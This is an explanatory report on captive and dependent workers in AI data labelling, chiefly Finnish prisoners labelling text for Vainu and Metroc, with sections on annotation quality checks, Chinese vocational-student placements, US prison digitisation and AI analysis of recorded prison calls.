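# Prisoners and other captive workers in AI data labelling, and the quality of the data they produce

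## What is data labelling, and when is a labelling workforce captive?

Data labelling, also called annotation, is the work of attaching answers or categories to texts, images or the outputs of AI models so that a model can learn from them. Anyone who does this work is a labeller, whatever their contract or legal status. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) explains that people mark the faces or faulty products in a set of pictures, and the software infers the rules for spotting them from these worked examples, without anyone writing the rules out.

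Most labellers live in poorer countries and are often paid very little, according to *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Some are captive workers, meaning that confinement, law or an institution's power prevents them from freely refusing or leaving the work. Since 2019 prisoners in Finland have labelled Finnish-language text for two companies, and some vocational students in China have had to label data to graduate. Dependent workers are legally free to leave, but displacement, immigration status or poverty leaves them with few alternatives.

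### One notice, from instructions to model

Metroc, a Finnish company with a search engine for building projects, wants a model that can read documents such as a town's notice about a planned block of flats and, as Maddie Chang put it on the blog OnLabor, tell open building work from closed. Its labellers answer questions such as "does this document include an approved building permit", an example given in the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*.

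The yes-or-no question is harder to answer when a notice reports that an owner has applied for a permit, or that the town has approved one and a neighbour has appealed. Someone at the company has to decide whether those cases count. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) distinguish the scheme, which lists the permitted labels (here yes and no), from the guidelines, which explain how to choose between them. They recommend testing both on a small batch full of hard cases, because a gap found late can mean labelling everything again. Guidelines can be quite specific. In a sample from an earlier Finnish project, reproduced in Rahkila's *Prisoners Involved in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), labellers had to mark "the city of Helsinki" as an organisation, not a place, in a sentence about the city hiring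 summer workers.

Metroc first teaches labellers what kinds of building project exist in Finland, who takes part in them and what phases they go through. The labellers then read short passages on a laptop and answer a yes-or-no question about each one, as in the scene in HITB's *These Prisoners Are Training AI*, a repost of a Wired story.

A single answer is not very reliable, since anyone can misread a line. Rahkila reported that several people answered the same question in the earlier Finnish project. A company can then use the majority answer, which Klie and colleagues found to be the usual way of settling differences in the published datasets they examined.

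A labelling project can also check a labeller's accuracy with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the others. The answers usually come from an expert. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, the researchers included 100 gold questions in every round and discarded all the work of any labeller who scored below 70%.

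Where no known answer exists, the company can look at agreement, meaning how often different labellers give the same answer to the same item. The raw percentage misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other, because people will often coincide by luck. Researchers therefore correct for chance. The best-known correction for two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two labellers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeller answers yes to one notice in ten. Two people guessing at that rate would agree on 82% of notices (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the two labellers actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

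Labellers can agree on a label that is wrong. If the guidelines don't mention applications and every labeller marks "has applied for a permit" as an approval, agreement is perfect but the label is wrong every time. Klie and colleagues write that agreement shows only that the process is reliable, and they advise also having someone inspect a sample by hand.

The notice and its final label form one training example. During training, the model guesses the answer for the notice, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the guess closer to the label. After enough repetitions over enough notices, the model can answer the question for notices that no labeller has seen. If a wrong label gets past the checks, training moves the model's guesses towards that wrong answer in the same way.

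### Labels without a right answer

The permit label is factual, since a clerk with the file could check whether the town approved a permit. Even the Helsinki example has a right answer once the guidelines have set one. Smart and colleagues argue that all "ground truth" in machine learning, the answers against which developers measure a model, is a human consensus, and that the paying client usually decides what it is. This matters little for building permits, but much more for a question such as whether a comment is abusive.

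Preference data record which of two or more model outputs a person judged better, and they are even harder to check. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) experiment, participants compared two answers and marked one as much better or slightly better, or called them about the same. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. There is no outside record that would show which of the two sessions was mistaken.

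Two reasonable labellers may also disagree because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people make these judgements under instructions, time pressure and the influence of their own culture. A labeller may weigh correctness against politeness and safety, but the model receives only the final choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) treats this loss of information as a main difficulty of the method.

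A reward model learns from many such pairs to give the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) describes this standard method. Developers then use the reward model's scores on new answers to train another model, such as a chatbot, to give answers that score well.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost of a human comparison at $2 to $5. It offers an AI judge as a substitute at a tenth of the price, though it ranks human judgement higher for quality. Its recipe uses three labellers per pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is only 67% agreement, so a pair is discarded if even one labeller disagrees, and the final data doesn't record the disagreement.

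### Five tests of captivity

To judge whether a worker is captive, it helps to ask whether they can refuse the work, leave it, change employer, live without it, and complain safely. Low pay and dull tasks are common in data labelling and do not by themselves make anyone captive.

| | Prisoner in a Finnish closed prison | Student on a compulsory placement | Refugee without a work permit | Crowd worker in a rich country |
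|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse? | Yes, in favour of another prison activity | Only by giving up the diploma | In law yes, in practice seldom | Yes |
| Leave? | The task, but not the prison | Only by giving up the diploma | Yes, at the cost of the income | Yes |
| Change employer? | No | Seldom, if the school picks the firm | Hardly | Yes |
| Live without it? | Yes | Without the wage perhaps, without the diploma no | Often not | Depends on other income |
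| Complain safely? | Uncertain | Doubtful | No | In part |

The prisoner's column differs from the others. A closed prison has locked wards and tightly controls movement, computers and contacts. Inmates are expected to take part in some activity but can choose which, so a prisoner can turn down labelling. Food and lodging do not depend on labelling, as an official of the Finnish prison service pointed out in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers* (Min, 2024). Prisoners cannot change employer, because the company's agreement is with the prison service.

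It is harder to say whether a prisoner can complain safely. Oğuz Alyanak, who studies working conditions at the Fairwork project in Oxford, declined to comment on the Finnish case but told Min that strict regulation can also keep problems at work out of public view. The prison service passed Min's questions to a prisoner, then translated the answers and sent them back. But Lehtiniemi, a researcher who has followed the projects, argues in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* that the same rules would stop a company from sending violent or disturbing material into a Finnish prison. This is a fair point, and it means that a confined worker can be safer from a client's demands than a free one.

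Prisoners' positions also vary. Hatton's *Coerced*, a study of American workers, describes prisoners who risk solitary confinement or losing a chance of parole if they disobey the officer overseeing their work. She calls this status coercion, meaning power over a person's standing and the rights that come with it, rather than over wages. She also finds it among doctoral students, whose supervisors decide when they may graduate, and undocumented workers, whose employers can expose them to deportation. She argues that the coercion is the same in kind across these groups but differs in intensity.

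Her account fits the student on a compulsory placement well, because the student needs the placement to graduate. This is the rule at secondary vocational schools across China, according to CHRD's *When Internships Enable Child Labor in China* (2026), a summary by the group Chinese Human Rights Defenders. Zhou and Chen (2023), in *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, found schools that used data labelling to meet the requirement. The sociologist Jenny Chan asked them whether students could raise a problem with their teacher "if the teacher was the one who sent them in". The worst evidence on whether students can get help comes from outside labelling. CHRD's *Genuine Free Choice* (2026) describes internships in which students asked for help and neither teachers nor factory managers appear to have stepped in. But one school in Zhejiang province did stop its labelling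 placements after students complained of low pay and overwork.

The refugee is a dependent worker rather than a captive one, because no institution holds her to the task. In *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*, Al Hammada (2024) describes leading a team of Syrian labellers in Lebanon, where registered refugees can get work permits only in farming, construction and cleaning. Other labelling platforms pay through accounts that refugees there cannot open. "I cannot refuse it even if I am not free," one of her colleagues said of a new project. Because they work outside the law, they also have no contract to complain under. A refugee in this position would find it harder to live without the job than the Finnish prisoner would, but she is still classed as dependent because the two terms describe what keeps a person in the work and do not rank hardship.

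Crowd work means doing small online tasks at piece rates through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers in rich countries can skip a task, quit or try another platform. But clients can often reject finished work and refuse to pay for it, and workers have little room to appeal, as Sarkar notes. A new treaty from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, partly addresses this. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would require states to ensure a review when a platform closes a worker's account or withholds pay, and to provide safe ways to resolve disputes. According to De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, delegates adopted it by 406 votes to 8, and it covers self-employed people who work online. It binds only states that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification,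 so it cannot apply anywhere before mid-2027.

Smart and colleagues would object to calling even crowd workers free. They write that the exchange between labeller and technology firm looks voluntary until one considers the conditions under which people enter it. This is hard to dispute for much of the industry. But if need alone counted as captivity, a large share of the world's labellers would be captive, and the term would no longer distinguish workers who are physically locked in.

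### Why it matters for the worker and for the data

The tests affect how much we can infer about a worker's preferences from the fact that they show up for work. If a crowd worker with other options keeps labelling, that is some evidence that the job suits them better than those options, but there is no such evidence when a student keeps labelling to get a diploma.

Whether labellers can complain is the test that matters most for data quality, because a labeller who cannot safely object to the conditions may not be able to object to the instructions either. Somebody has to tell the company that its guidelines omit permit applications, and the labeller reading the notices is most likely to notice. Klie and colleagues advise project managers to ask labellers for this kind of feedback, but Smart and colleagues write that labellers seldom get the chance to question the labels they have to apply.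 The Syrian team in Lebanon has no direct contact with clients. Al Hammada reports that the team's guidelines often miss cases, and that when a client clarifies them after delivery, the team redoes the work for no extra pay.

How far this applies to prisons is a matter of inference. In the first Finnish project, the company saw each completed task but never learned who had done it. This protected the prisoner's privacy but presumably made it harder to discuss a bad question with the person who had answered it. Sarkar suggests that the threat of refused payment pushes crowd workers to follow even flawed instructions. Prisoners in Metroc's project, by contrast, get the same allowance as for other prison work, so they have less reason to give the answer they think the client wants, though they may also have less reason to take care.

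Gold questions, which are tasks with known answers planted among the real ones, can catch a careless labeller when the label is factual. Preference data has no known answers, so gold questions will not show whether boredom, fear or a wish to please the supervisor has shifted someone's choices.

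## How did prisoners in Finland come to label data?

Each of the two Finnish projects began when the founder of a small technology company needed people who could read Finnish and thought of prisons. Tuomas Rasila's company, Vainu, which sells data that helps businesses find customers, announced its project in March 2019. Metroc, a search engine for building projects, signed its agreement with the Finnish prison service in April 2022. Its founder, Jussi Virnala, had once been a summer trainee at the Ministry of Justice. He told Min that he just called a contact at the prison service, where people "were immediately really excited about it".

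The fullest account of the first project is Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's *Prisoners Training AI* (2022). The two University of Helsinki researchers interviewed Vainu's representatives and prison officials and read the project's documents. They had just obtained permits to observe and interview prisoners when COVID-19 closed the prisons to visitors, so their account of Vainu's labellers relies on what people who supplied or supervised the work told them. An earlier abstract of theirs, printed in Kaun, Velkova and colleagues' *In the Shadows of the Digital Economy* (2020), lists observations of prisoners at work among its sources, presumably because they still expected to carry them out.

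### Why Vainu ran short of Finnish readers

Vainu collects text from financial statements, business news, social media and company websites, and its models turn it into structured records about companies. When a model could not recognise something, Vainu's system automatically ordered more labels from an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A large screen in the company's Helsinki office showed statistics on this work.

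The method worked in English but not in Finnish. "Nokia" can mean a town, a company or a mobile phone, and a labeller has to understand the Finnish sentence to know which. Mechanical Turk had too few workers who understood Finnish, and machine translation into English produced too many errors. Vainu had also given the work to interns and considered staffing agencies, and in other small-language markets it had used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The company told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that none of these options suited machine learning. Interns and freelancers work through a batch and stop, but Vainu wanted many people available all the time, because once a model had learned to solve one problem, there was another that needed new labels.

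Cost seems to explain a good deal of Vainu's difficulty, although the company put it down more to this pattern of demand. The researchers think Finns are scarce on Mechanical Turk because welfare benefits make very low-paid work unattractive in Finland. A company offering ordinary Finnish wages would presumably have had less trouble. Vainu paid the prison service by the task, at a price within the usual range for online click work. The service set that price as it does for other prison work, by estimating how many tasks prisoners would finish in a given time.

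Rasila also liked the idea. He told the researchers that he gets his ideas by making extremes meet, and he was pleased that "an unwanted, low-end workforce can participate in high-end development". The publicity probably helped too. When the story broke, Lilly Irani, who studies the politics of high-tech work, pointed out the project's marketing angle to the news site The Verge.

### Ten laptops in three wards

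The pilot ran for 15 months in two closed prisons, one in Helsinki and one in Turku. A few dozen prisoners from three wards took part. The two prisons had ten workstations between them, according to both Fortune (2019) and Rahkila, the prison service official who presented the project at a conference that May. Prisoners shared the workstations, so one might work in the morning and another in the afternoon. They typically worked no more than a few hours a day.

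The prisoners did two kinds of task. In one, they read a text about a business and answered a simple question, such as whether it concerned a company acquisition. In the other, they marked words in different colours: green for organisations, yellow for places, red for people and violet for job titles. The rule about when to mark "the city of Helsinki" as an organisation belongs to this second task, which teaches a model what researchers call named-entity recognition.

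The laptops were the main security problem, since prisoners in closed wards have little or no access to the internet. A prison counsellor told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that staff might assume a prisoner with a computer would "go to the dark web to buy drugs". Rahkila described the precautions that the service agreed with Vainu:

- Each laptop ran in kiosk mode, like a ticket machine at a railway station, and could open only Vainu's task application.
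- It connected through a sealed SIM card, and the mobile operator limited the connection to a few approved addresses.
- It kept no data after shutdown, and its USB ports did not work.
- It carried its own identification code, so that staff could trace it after a fault or theft.

These measures also stopped labellers from looking up a company they had never heard of, so they had to decide from the text or ask someone in the room.

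Prisoners logged in with individual codes that prison staff gave them. Vainu's system could link each finished task to a pseudonymous ID, but the company did not control or know who logged in with each ID. It stressed that it was interested only in the finished labels, not in how the prison arranged the work. Clients in crowd work also commonly see ID numbers instead of names, but a crowd-work platform normally ties each account to one person, while Vainu had to rely on prison staff for that. If two prisoners had used the same code, Vainu's record for that "labeller" would have mixed their work, though there is no report that this happened.

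Prison officers supervised the work in rooms set aside for it. The counsellor who oversaw the women's labelling said they sat silently at their computers in a shared space, concentrating, and sometimes asked one another how to solve a problem. This account is second-hand, but it is one of very few descriptions of the labelling itself. The project put the same question to several people, and their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if they discussed it first.

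Researchers often call this kind of labour ghost work, because an AI company's customers never see the people who do it. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein think the term only partly fits the prison. Vainu built the software that carried tasks back and forth, but prison staff found the labellers and considered whether the work would be good for each one, which nobody does on Mechanical Turk.

### Which prisoners got the work

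The service first offered labelling in a women's ward inside an otherwise male prison. By May 2019 the work had also started in a men's ward in the other prison. Officials thought it also suited young people in mostly adult prisons and prisoners who live apart from the rest, often at their own request, such as some sex offenders. These prisoners often cannot join in woodwork or metalwork, which are done in a group in a workshop. Labelling needs a table and a laptop, and in theory a prisoner could do it alone in a cell.

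None of these reasons concerns how well someone reads. Officials told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that many people in closed wards struggle with learning and lack confidence in their ability to learn, and they valued labelling partly because it would make them read. A prison service interested in rehabilitation therefore has reason to pick people who need the practice, whereas a client paying for labels would pick the strongest readers. Vainu was nonetheless pleased with the quality of the work.

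### What the prison service hoped for

Finnish prisons welcomed a new client because they were losing other work. Companies that had once sent them simple jobs could get those jobs done more cheaply in poorer countries. Typical prison work in Finland includes packing screws and folding laundry, and the counsellor said that in such work you can "check your brain at the door". In neighbouring Sweden, factory work became a central part of prison life after the Second World War, according to a historical abstract in Kaun and colleagues, and prisoners there have made envelopes and laid cables.

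Rahkila also listed practical advantages. Labelling took up little room and required almost no investment, and staff could teach it quickly enough to employ people on short sentences. Officials noted that a computer, unlike a hammer, would be hard to use to hurt anyone. They judged news articles harmless to read and found nothing objectionable in helping a company's clients sell more efficiently.

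Above all, they hoped the work would prepare prisoners for life outside. Rahkila argued that people need digital skills at school, at work and for public services, and that guided work on a computer could make prisoners less afraid of using one. The aim was modest, and officials stressed to Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that success in prison comes in very small steps.

### What the prisoners wanted

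The prisoners' own wishes are the hardest to establish. Rasila supposed they would feel empowered, because each finished task improves the AI and so helps society, and officials supposed they would gain confidence. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein write that prisoners may well have shared such hopes, but that the pilot was based on what other people hoped for them.

Prison officials told the researchers more than once about a woman from a marginalised ethnic minority who had no experience with computers and tried the work after some encouragement. She enjoyed reading news she would never otherwise have come across, grew more comfortable with the computer, and liked being able to say that she had helped create AI while serving her sentence. There is no reason to doubt the story, but the officials chose to tell it, and it concerns one of a few dozen people. Labelling paid the higher of the two levels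 of the activity allowance, the small payment prisoners get for taking part in work or study, so some may have chosen it for the money.

### Why Vainu stopped

By early 2020 both sides said they were satisfied. They planned to bring in more wards, and the prison service had trained staff in other prisons as supervisors. That summer Vainu ended the project, which surprised the officials and the researchers. A new management team, with no first-hand experience of the prison work, had decided that the work was not part of the core business. The officials tried to persuade the company to continue, citing the researchers' proposal as proof of the project's value, but failed.

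Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein blame the decision on short-sighted private interests and the new managers' lack of imagination, which may be a little unfair to Vainu. Rasila had treated the pilot as a proof of concept, showing that almost anyone willing could do the labelling while software checked the results. He and his colleagues had half-seriously discussed a platform that would send tasks to any place where people have time to spare, but building one was outside Vainu's line of business. The researchers report no complaint about the labels and no public pressure behind the decision. The prison service had used staff time on a form of rehabilitation that depended on a single customer, and it had no say in whether that customer stayed.

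### The normality principle and the Smart Prison

The service kept bringing computers into its prisons after Vainu left. The usual justification is the normality principle, the Nordic rule that prison life should resemble life outside as closely as possible. Under Finland's Imprisonment Act of 2005, the loss of liberty is the whole punishment, and prisons may not add further hardship. As people outside come to deal with banks, landlords and the benefits office online, prison life without computers grows less like life outside.

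*Incarcerated People's Limitations of Digital Agency and Re-entry into Digitalised Society* (Järveläinen and Rantanen, 2026) describes two readings of the principle, both taken from earlier research. In the intrinsic reading, normal conditions are a goal in themselves, while in the instrumental reading they are a means to something else, usually a life without crime after release. The service mostly justifies labelling on instrumental grounds, presenting the work as preparation for release. The project would be harder to justify under the intrinsic reading, because people outside prison normally get a wage for their work.

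Finnish practice also falls short of the principle. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein call the country's closed prisons "harsh and hopeless places", drawing on Ruckenstein's earlier fieldwork in one. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee has long criticised the primitive cells in the oldest prison buildings.

The most visible result of the push for computers is the Smart Prison, a project that ran from 2018 to 2022. Its first site was a new women's prison in Hämeenlinna. Puolakka, who managed the project, writes in *Smart Prison* that each of the prison's hundred cells got its own device in March 2021. Prisoners can use it to write to staff, order from the canteen and make supervised video calls. *Digital Inclusion in Finnish Smart Prison* (Järveläinen and Rantanen, 2026) reports that two men's prisons had followed by 2023 and that expansion then stalled for lack of money. In Finland's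 other closed prisons for men, prisoners share laptops and need permission to use them.

Internet access is limited even in Hämeenlinna. Prisoners can open only approved websites and cannot send anything through them. Staff hold the prisoners' electronic identification, so a woman looking for a flat has to ask a social worker to log in for her. One 54-year-old prisoner told the researchers that the system was "basically designed for children".

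The labelling is separate from the Smart Prison, though news reports tend to present them together. During the Vainu pilot, the prison authorities were already planning to put terminals in cells, and labelling on them would have fitted those plans. But in the Metroc project, prisoners label on separate computers used only for this work, and they have also done it in prisons other than the Smart Prison's first site.

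### Metroc's building notices

The Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced the agreement with Metroc on 11 April 2022, almost two years after Vainu left. The service planned a one-year pilot with 12 workstations in the Helsinki, Turku, Hämeenlinna and Sukeva prisons. Helsinki and Turku had also hosted the Vainu pilot, and the service cited that experience as evidence that such work suits a prison.

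Metroc came for much the same reason as Vainu. Its models had to learn both Finnish and the vocabulary of construction, and hiring native speakers in a high-wage country is expensive. The prisoners answered yes-or-no questions, which was simpler than marking names in colours. Besides the question about building permits, the service gave the example "is the contractor of this project chosen in this document". By 2024 the introductory course on the building industry also covered AI.

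Like the permit question, this one leaves some cases open, such as a notice that names a preferred bidder before anyone has signed a contract. The Metroc project had at least one way to settle such cases that published accounts of Vainu's project do not mention. *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*, a press release from the Prison and Probation Service of Finland about a year into the project, describes monthly meetings between Metroc's developers and the prisons' work supervisors, which is much more contact than Vainu wanted. In the release, Virnala says the company continually updates the tasks and the application to meet the prisoners' needs. The labellers do not seem to attend the meetings, so a prisoner who finds a question ambiguous has to rely on a supervisor to pass the problem on.

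The same press release reports that 11 women had taken part in Hämeenlinna and gives no figures for the other three prisons. It describes the labellers as mainly people for whom the prisons had no other suitable work. Some could not work in groups for security reasons, and others could not do physical work for health reasons. As in the first project, the prisons seem to have chosen people because they could not do other work. Puolakka says in the release that labelling develops reading comprehension and concentration, which prisoners often have problems with, so Metroc was relying on some labellers whose reading the prison hoped to improve.

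According to the release, which the parties wrote themselves, all of them were satisfied. Virnala said Metroc was glad to teach prisoners something and employ them. The service also called the prisoners' work "a necessary resource" for the company.

### A shift in 2024

In Min's account from September 2024, the latest detailed one, prisoners sat three to a room, and sessions typically lasted three hours with a break.

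At this scale, the project could produce little data. If all 12 planned workstations were busy for one three-hour session, the prisons would supply 36 hours of labelling a day, about as much as five full-time office workers. A second session would double that. Metroc acknowledged that it could not rely on prisoners alone, and its own staff, including Virnala, also labelled documents. Lehtiniemi said that people in the prisons had told him the work could not grow much because its purpose was rehabilitation and there were too few prisoners. A Finnish company that needed large amounts of data would "have to look elsewhere than the prisons".

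Min also reports the only direct statement longer than a phrase from a labeller in either project. It comes from a prisoner who used the name Robin and whose answers the prison service translated for Min. Robin had chosen labelling to spend time on something meaningful, out of curiosity about AI, and for the money. But Robin preferred physical work and now did the labelling "to pass the time and to get money". Robin had also learned what AI is and found some rhythm in everyday life.

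These answers are more mixed than one might expect from a text that went through the authorities, which makes them more believable. Rasila had imagined that prisoners would be motivated by helping society, and officials had talked mostly about skills. Robin mentioned neither as a motive, although one prisoner's answers can't show what the others wanted. Rahkila told Min that most of those who had tried the work wished to continue. She said some prisoners were afraid of it at first because of bad experiences at school or work, but then found that it was not complicated.

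### Research on the second project, and its status in 2026

The Metroc project gave researchers the access that the pandemic had denied them in the first project. In 2023 the University of Helsinki began a study in which researchers would watch the labelling, interview the supervisors and talk with the prisoners. Lehtiniemi called it an ongoing case study in a blog post responding to Wired's report on the prisons, and he was still following the work when he spoke to Min a year later. His public remarks concern the prison's rules and aims more than the labellers' experience, so they do not supply what the first study lacked.

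Min's article is also the latest dated description of the work. By September 2024, the work had continued for well over a year past its planned first year, and Rahkila was coordinating it. It is unclear whether it is still running in late 2026.

Finland held 2,748 prisoners in 2019, when Vainu's pilot began. By September 2026 it held about 3,900, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland considers sending prisoners abroad to ease overcrowding* (2026), and the Ministry of Justice had just published a study on renting prison places in another country. Crowding could make labelling more attractive, since a laptop takes up less room than a workshop, but it could also leave too few staff to supervise the work. The supply of labellers has probably grown more slowly than the number of prisoners, because around 950 prisoners are foreign nationals, and some of them presumably do not read Finnish well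 enough to label Finnish text.

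## Where else do confined or dependent people label data?

Finland's two projects appear to be the only prison labelling programmes described in detail. Nobody seems to have documented a similar one in the United States, Britain, China, India or the other Nordic countries. This is weak evidence that none exists, because prison services publish so little about prisoners' work. About 11.7 million people are in prison worldwide, according to *Prison work* (2026) by Penal Reform International, a campaigning organisation. Experts it consulted said that even the number who work is often hard to obtain. Some American states report on their prison industries, but these sometimes employ as little as 1% of prisoners. The Dutch system sorts prison jobs into broad payroll categories. Such figures could easily miss a labelling programme that uses a dozen laptops in a few wards.

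In 2010, an outsourcing company in India planned prison work similar to data labelling. Radiant Info Systems intended to open a centre in Cherlapally Central Jail, near Hyderabad, where prisoners would do data entry and back-office work, mainly for banks. The Register's *Outsourcing goes inside* (2010) put the planned workforce at 200, working in three shifts around the clock. The planners chose this jail because 40% of its prisoners were well educated, whereas the Finnish prisons gave labelling partly to people who needed practice in reading. By that November, the company was training 13 prisoners, nine of them graduates, who would then train others, according to Governance Now's *BPO coming up in AP jail* (2010). It is unclear whether the centre ever reached its planned size.

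Elsewhere in the Nordic countries, prisoners have done more physical work for the information industry. *The Prison Media Complex* (Stiernstedt and Kaun, 2021), which uses Sweden as its main example, describes how prisoners helped make telephone systems, computer hardware and newspaper stands after the Second World War.

### Yearbooks, newspapers and family records

The nearest precedent for the Finnish projects is in American prisons, where prisoners turn old documents into searchable data. From at least 2013 until March 2022, prisoners in Oklahoma scanned and processed high-school yearbooks for the Yearbook Project. The state's prison industries offered the service free to schools, libraries and museums. Howard (2026), in *Who Digitized Your Sources?*, cites local reporting that the workers earned $1.45 an hour, while the corrections department earned $7.25 for each hour of their labour.

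The project brought the department $629,740 over two years. *Digitization and Exploitation* (Howard, 2023) also takes this figure from local reporting. If all the money was earned at $7.25 an hour, the prisoners worked about 43,000 hours a year, roughly as much as 20 full-time employees. The 12 workstations planned for Metroc's project in Finland would supply about 9,000 hours a year if each were used for one three-hour session every weekday. A prison system can evidently run data work on a larger scale when it treats the work as a source of revenue than when it treats it as rehabilitation.

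Other American prisoners type records into databases. In South Dakota they enter state census data for $0.25 an hour, and at the Washington State Penitentiary 11 prisoners indexed 77 years of old newspapers, according to the library news site LISNews. The most widespread scheme seems to be run by FamilySearch, the Mormon church's genealogy organisation, which says that dozens of American prisons and jails take part. Indexers type up the contents of photographed historical records. Prisoners use a restricted version of the software, and FamilySearch supplies hardware and local volunteers. The prisoners are unpaid, as are the volunteers who do the same indexing outside prison.

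Indexing closely resembles data labelling, because the indexer attaches the correct text to an image, and a model could learn to read handwriting from these pairs. But FamilySearch presents the results as a search tool for people tracing their relatives, so the prisoners' work is a precedent for labelling rather than an example of it.

At the Cache County jail in Utah, about 150 people were eligible for work programmes, and 23 had enrolled in the genealogy class in the month that HuffPost described. The low enrolment suggests that nobody had to join, although the class may also have had few places. Prisoners gave different reasons for joining. One told a church newspaper that he wanted to be of service to others. Another told a recruiter in Utah, "I would have done anything to get out of my cell."

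Recollection Wisconsin, which helps the state's libraries and museums put their collections online, advises them not to use prison labour. It says that prisoners earn little or nothing, that American minimum-wage law does not protect them, that they may be forced to work, and that outsiders have little oversight of their conditions. It also worries that organisations which send the work to prisons miss chances to involve their local communities and to work with others who build digital collections.

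People who use the finished records can seldom tell who made them. Howard found no such work in Canadian prisons, but points out that Canadian researchers rely on international genealogy companies that have used prison labour. A librarian at the Johnson County Library read her earlier article and set out to add a note about prison labour to the library's online yearbooks, which took eighteen months. A training set built from such records would presumably carry no note. Prisoners outside Finland may therefore have helped to train models without anyone knowing, though there is no direct evidence of this.

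### Recorded calls as training data

Prisoners in the United States also supply AI training data without labelling it, through their phone calls. In 2023, Securus Technologies, which sells phone services to prisons, began building AI tools from its archive of recorded calls. It trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. By late 2025 the company had been testing a broader model for about a year, at places it would not name. The software flags suspicious conversations, and a person then decides whether to act. 10News reported that Securus says it can also build models for a particular state or county.

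A language model can learn from transcripts by guessing the next word, so nobody has to label them first. The prisoner's part in this fits what Kaun and colleagues call "the work of being tracked", in which monitoring turns a prisoner's daily life into data. They distinguish this from repetitive digital tasks.

Prisoners hear a notice that the company is recording the call, but most probably do not know that the recording may train a model. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, objects that Securus pays them nothing for the data and is "actually charging them while collecting" it. In October 2025 the American communications regulator voted to raise its limits on call prices, in one case from 6 to 11 cents a minute. The new policy lets phone companies pass the cost of recording and monitoring calls on to callers.

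This kind of monitoring has spread quickly. In 2017, LEO Technologies began selling software that transcribes calls and searches them for keywords, and at least three states used it to look for mentions of coronavirus during the pandemic. Several large prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring a standard part of their service, according to The Marshall Project (2025). *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) describes a tool LEO added in July 2026 that identifies who is speaking.

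New York City plans a new five-year contract with Securus worth about $23 million. StateScoop's *Despite AI call-monitoring concerns, NYC corrections plans to renew $23M telecom contract* reports public defenders' objection that the call monitoring also covers prisoners' friends and families. Many people who use the city's jail phones are awaiting trial and have not been convicted. The immigration agency ICE wants to build voice profiles of its detainees from millions of archived calls. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the agency told potential suppliers in October 2026 that it had not yet decided how long to keep the profiles.

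These callers are less able to refuse than the Finnish labellers. A Finnish prisoner who dislikes labelling can choose another activity, but an American prisoner can keep a conversation out of the archive only by not phoning home.

### Students on compulsory placements in China

Outside prisons, the clearest case of captive labelling involves Chinese vocational students. Lucy, a pseudonym, was studying computer science at a school in Shandong province when it sent her whole class to a labelling centre in March 2021. The school told the class that anyone who did not finish would not graduate. Lucy told Zhou and Chen that for four months she spent eight hours a day sorting audio files, tagging children in surveillance footage and telling trees from pedestrians in videos for self-driving cars. She slept in a company dormitory, four to a room, and earned a little over 1,000 yuan ($137) a month,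 about 80% of the local minimum wage.

Lucy stayed at the company for another year after the placement ended, then left because the pay was too low. Only that extra year is good evidence of how she rated the job against her other options.

Vocational students in China seem to have commonly worked as data labellers. A manager at one labelling company said that they made up 60% of his labellers, and the owner of another firm guessed that they made up 20% to 30% of labellers nationwide. Neither gave his name. Mengdong, a labelling firm in Guizhou whose founder also runs a college, used 1,461 students in 2021 and earned more than 19 million yuan from their work, according to state media. A teacher who also worked for the firm said that the students' teachers managed them. Mengdong said that it paid the students and that those from the countryside could use their work to offset school fees.

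For *Global data empires*, Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) visited 11 labelling sites across China between July 2019 and January 2024 and conducted 192 interviews, 102 of them with labellers and their immediate supervisors. One large site in Guizhou employed only vocational students. At a small subcontractor elsewhere, interns received a basic wage of 1,500 yuan a month plus up to 500 yuan in bonuses and subsidies, while full-time staff started at 3,000 yuan. The researchers also saw labellers' wages fall across the industry over the five years. They attributed the fall at the smaller outsourcing firms to software that could handle more complex cases, which reduced the need for highly capable labellers, and to subcontractors who moved the work to poorer towns.

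The fieldwork supports the journalists' account, but the two are not fully independent. Bingqing Xia, one of the three researchers, was also a source for Zhou and Chen. She told them about a student who lived in a dormitory during her labelling placement and was banned from going home for six months.

China has since tightened its rules on placements. Regulations that took effect around the start of 2022 require firms to pay interns at least the minimum wage, forbid schools to take a share of the pay, and rule out placements made up only of simple, repetitive tasks. The earlier regulations explicitly barred students who failed the placement from graduating. Under the new rules, the placement is an "important basis for graduation", and parents can reject the school's choice and arrange another. But the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026) points out that the rules don't explain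 how to do this, and many parents may not know that they can.

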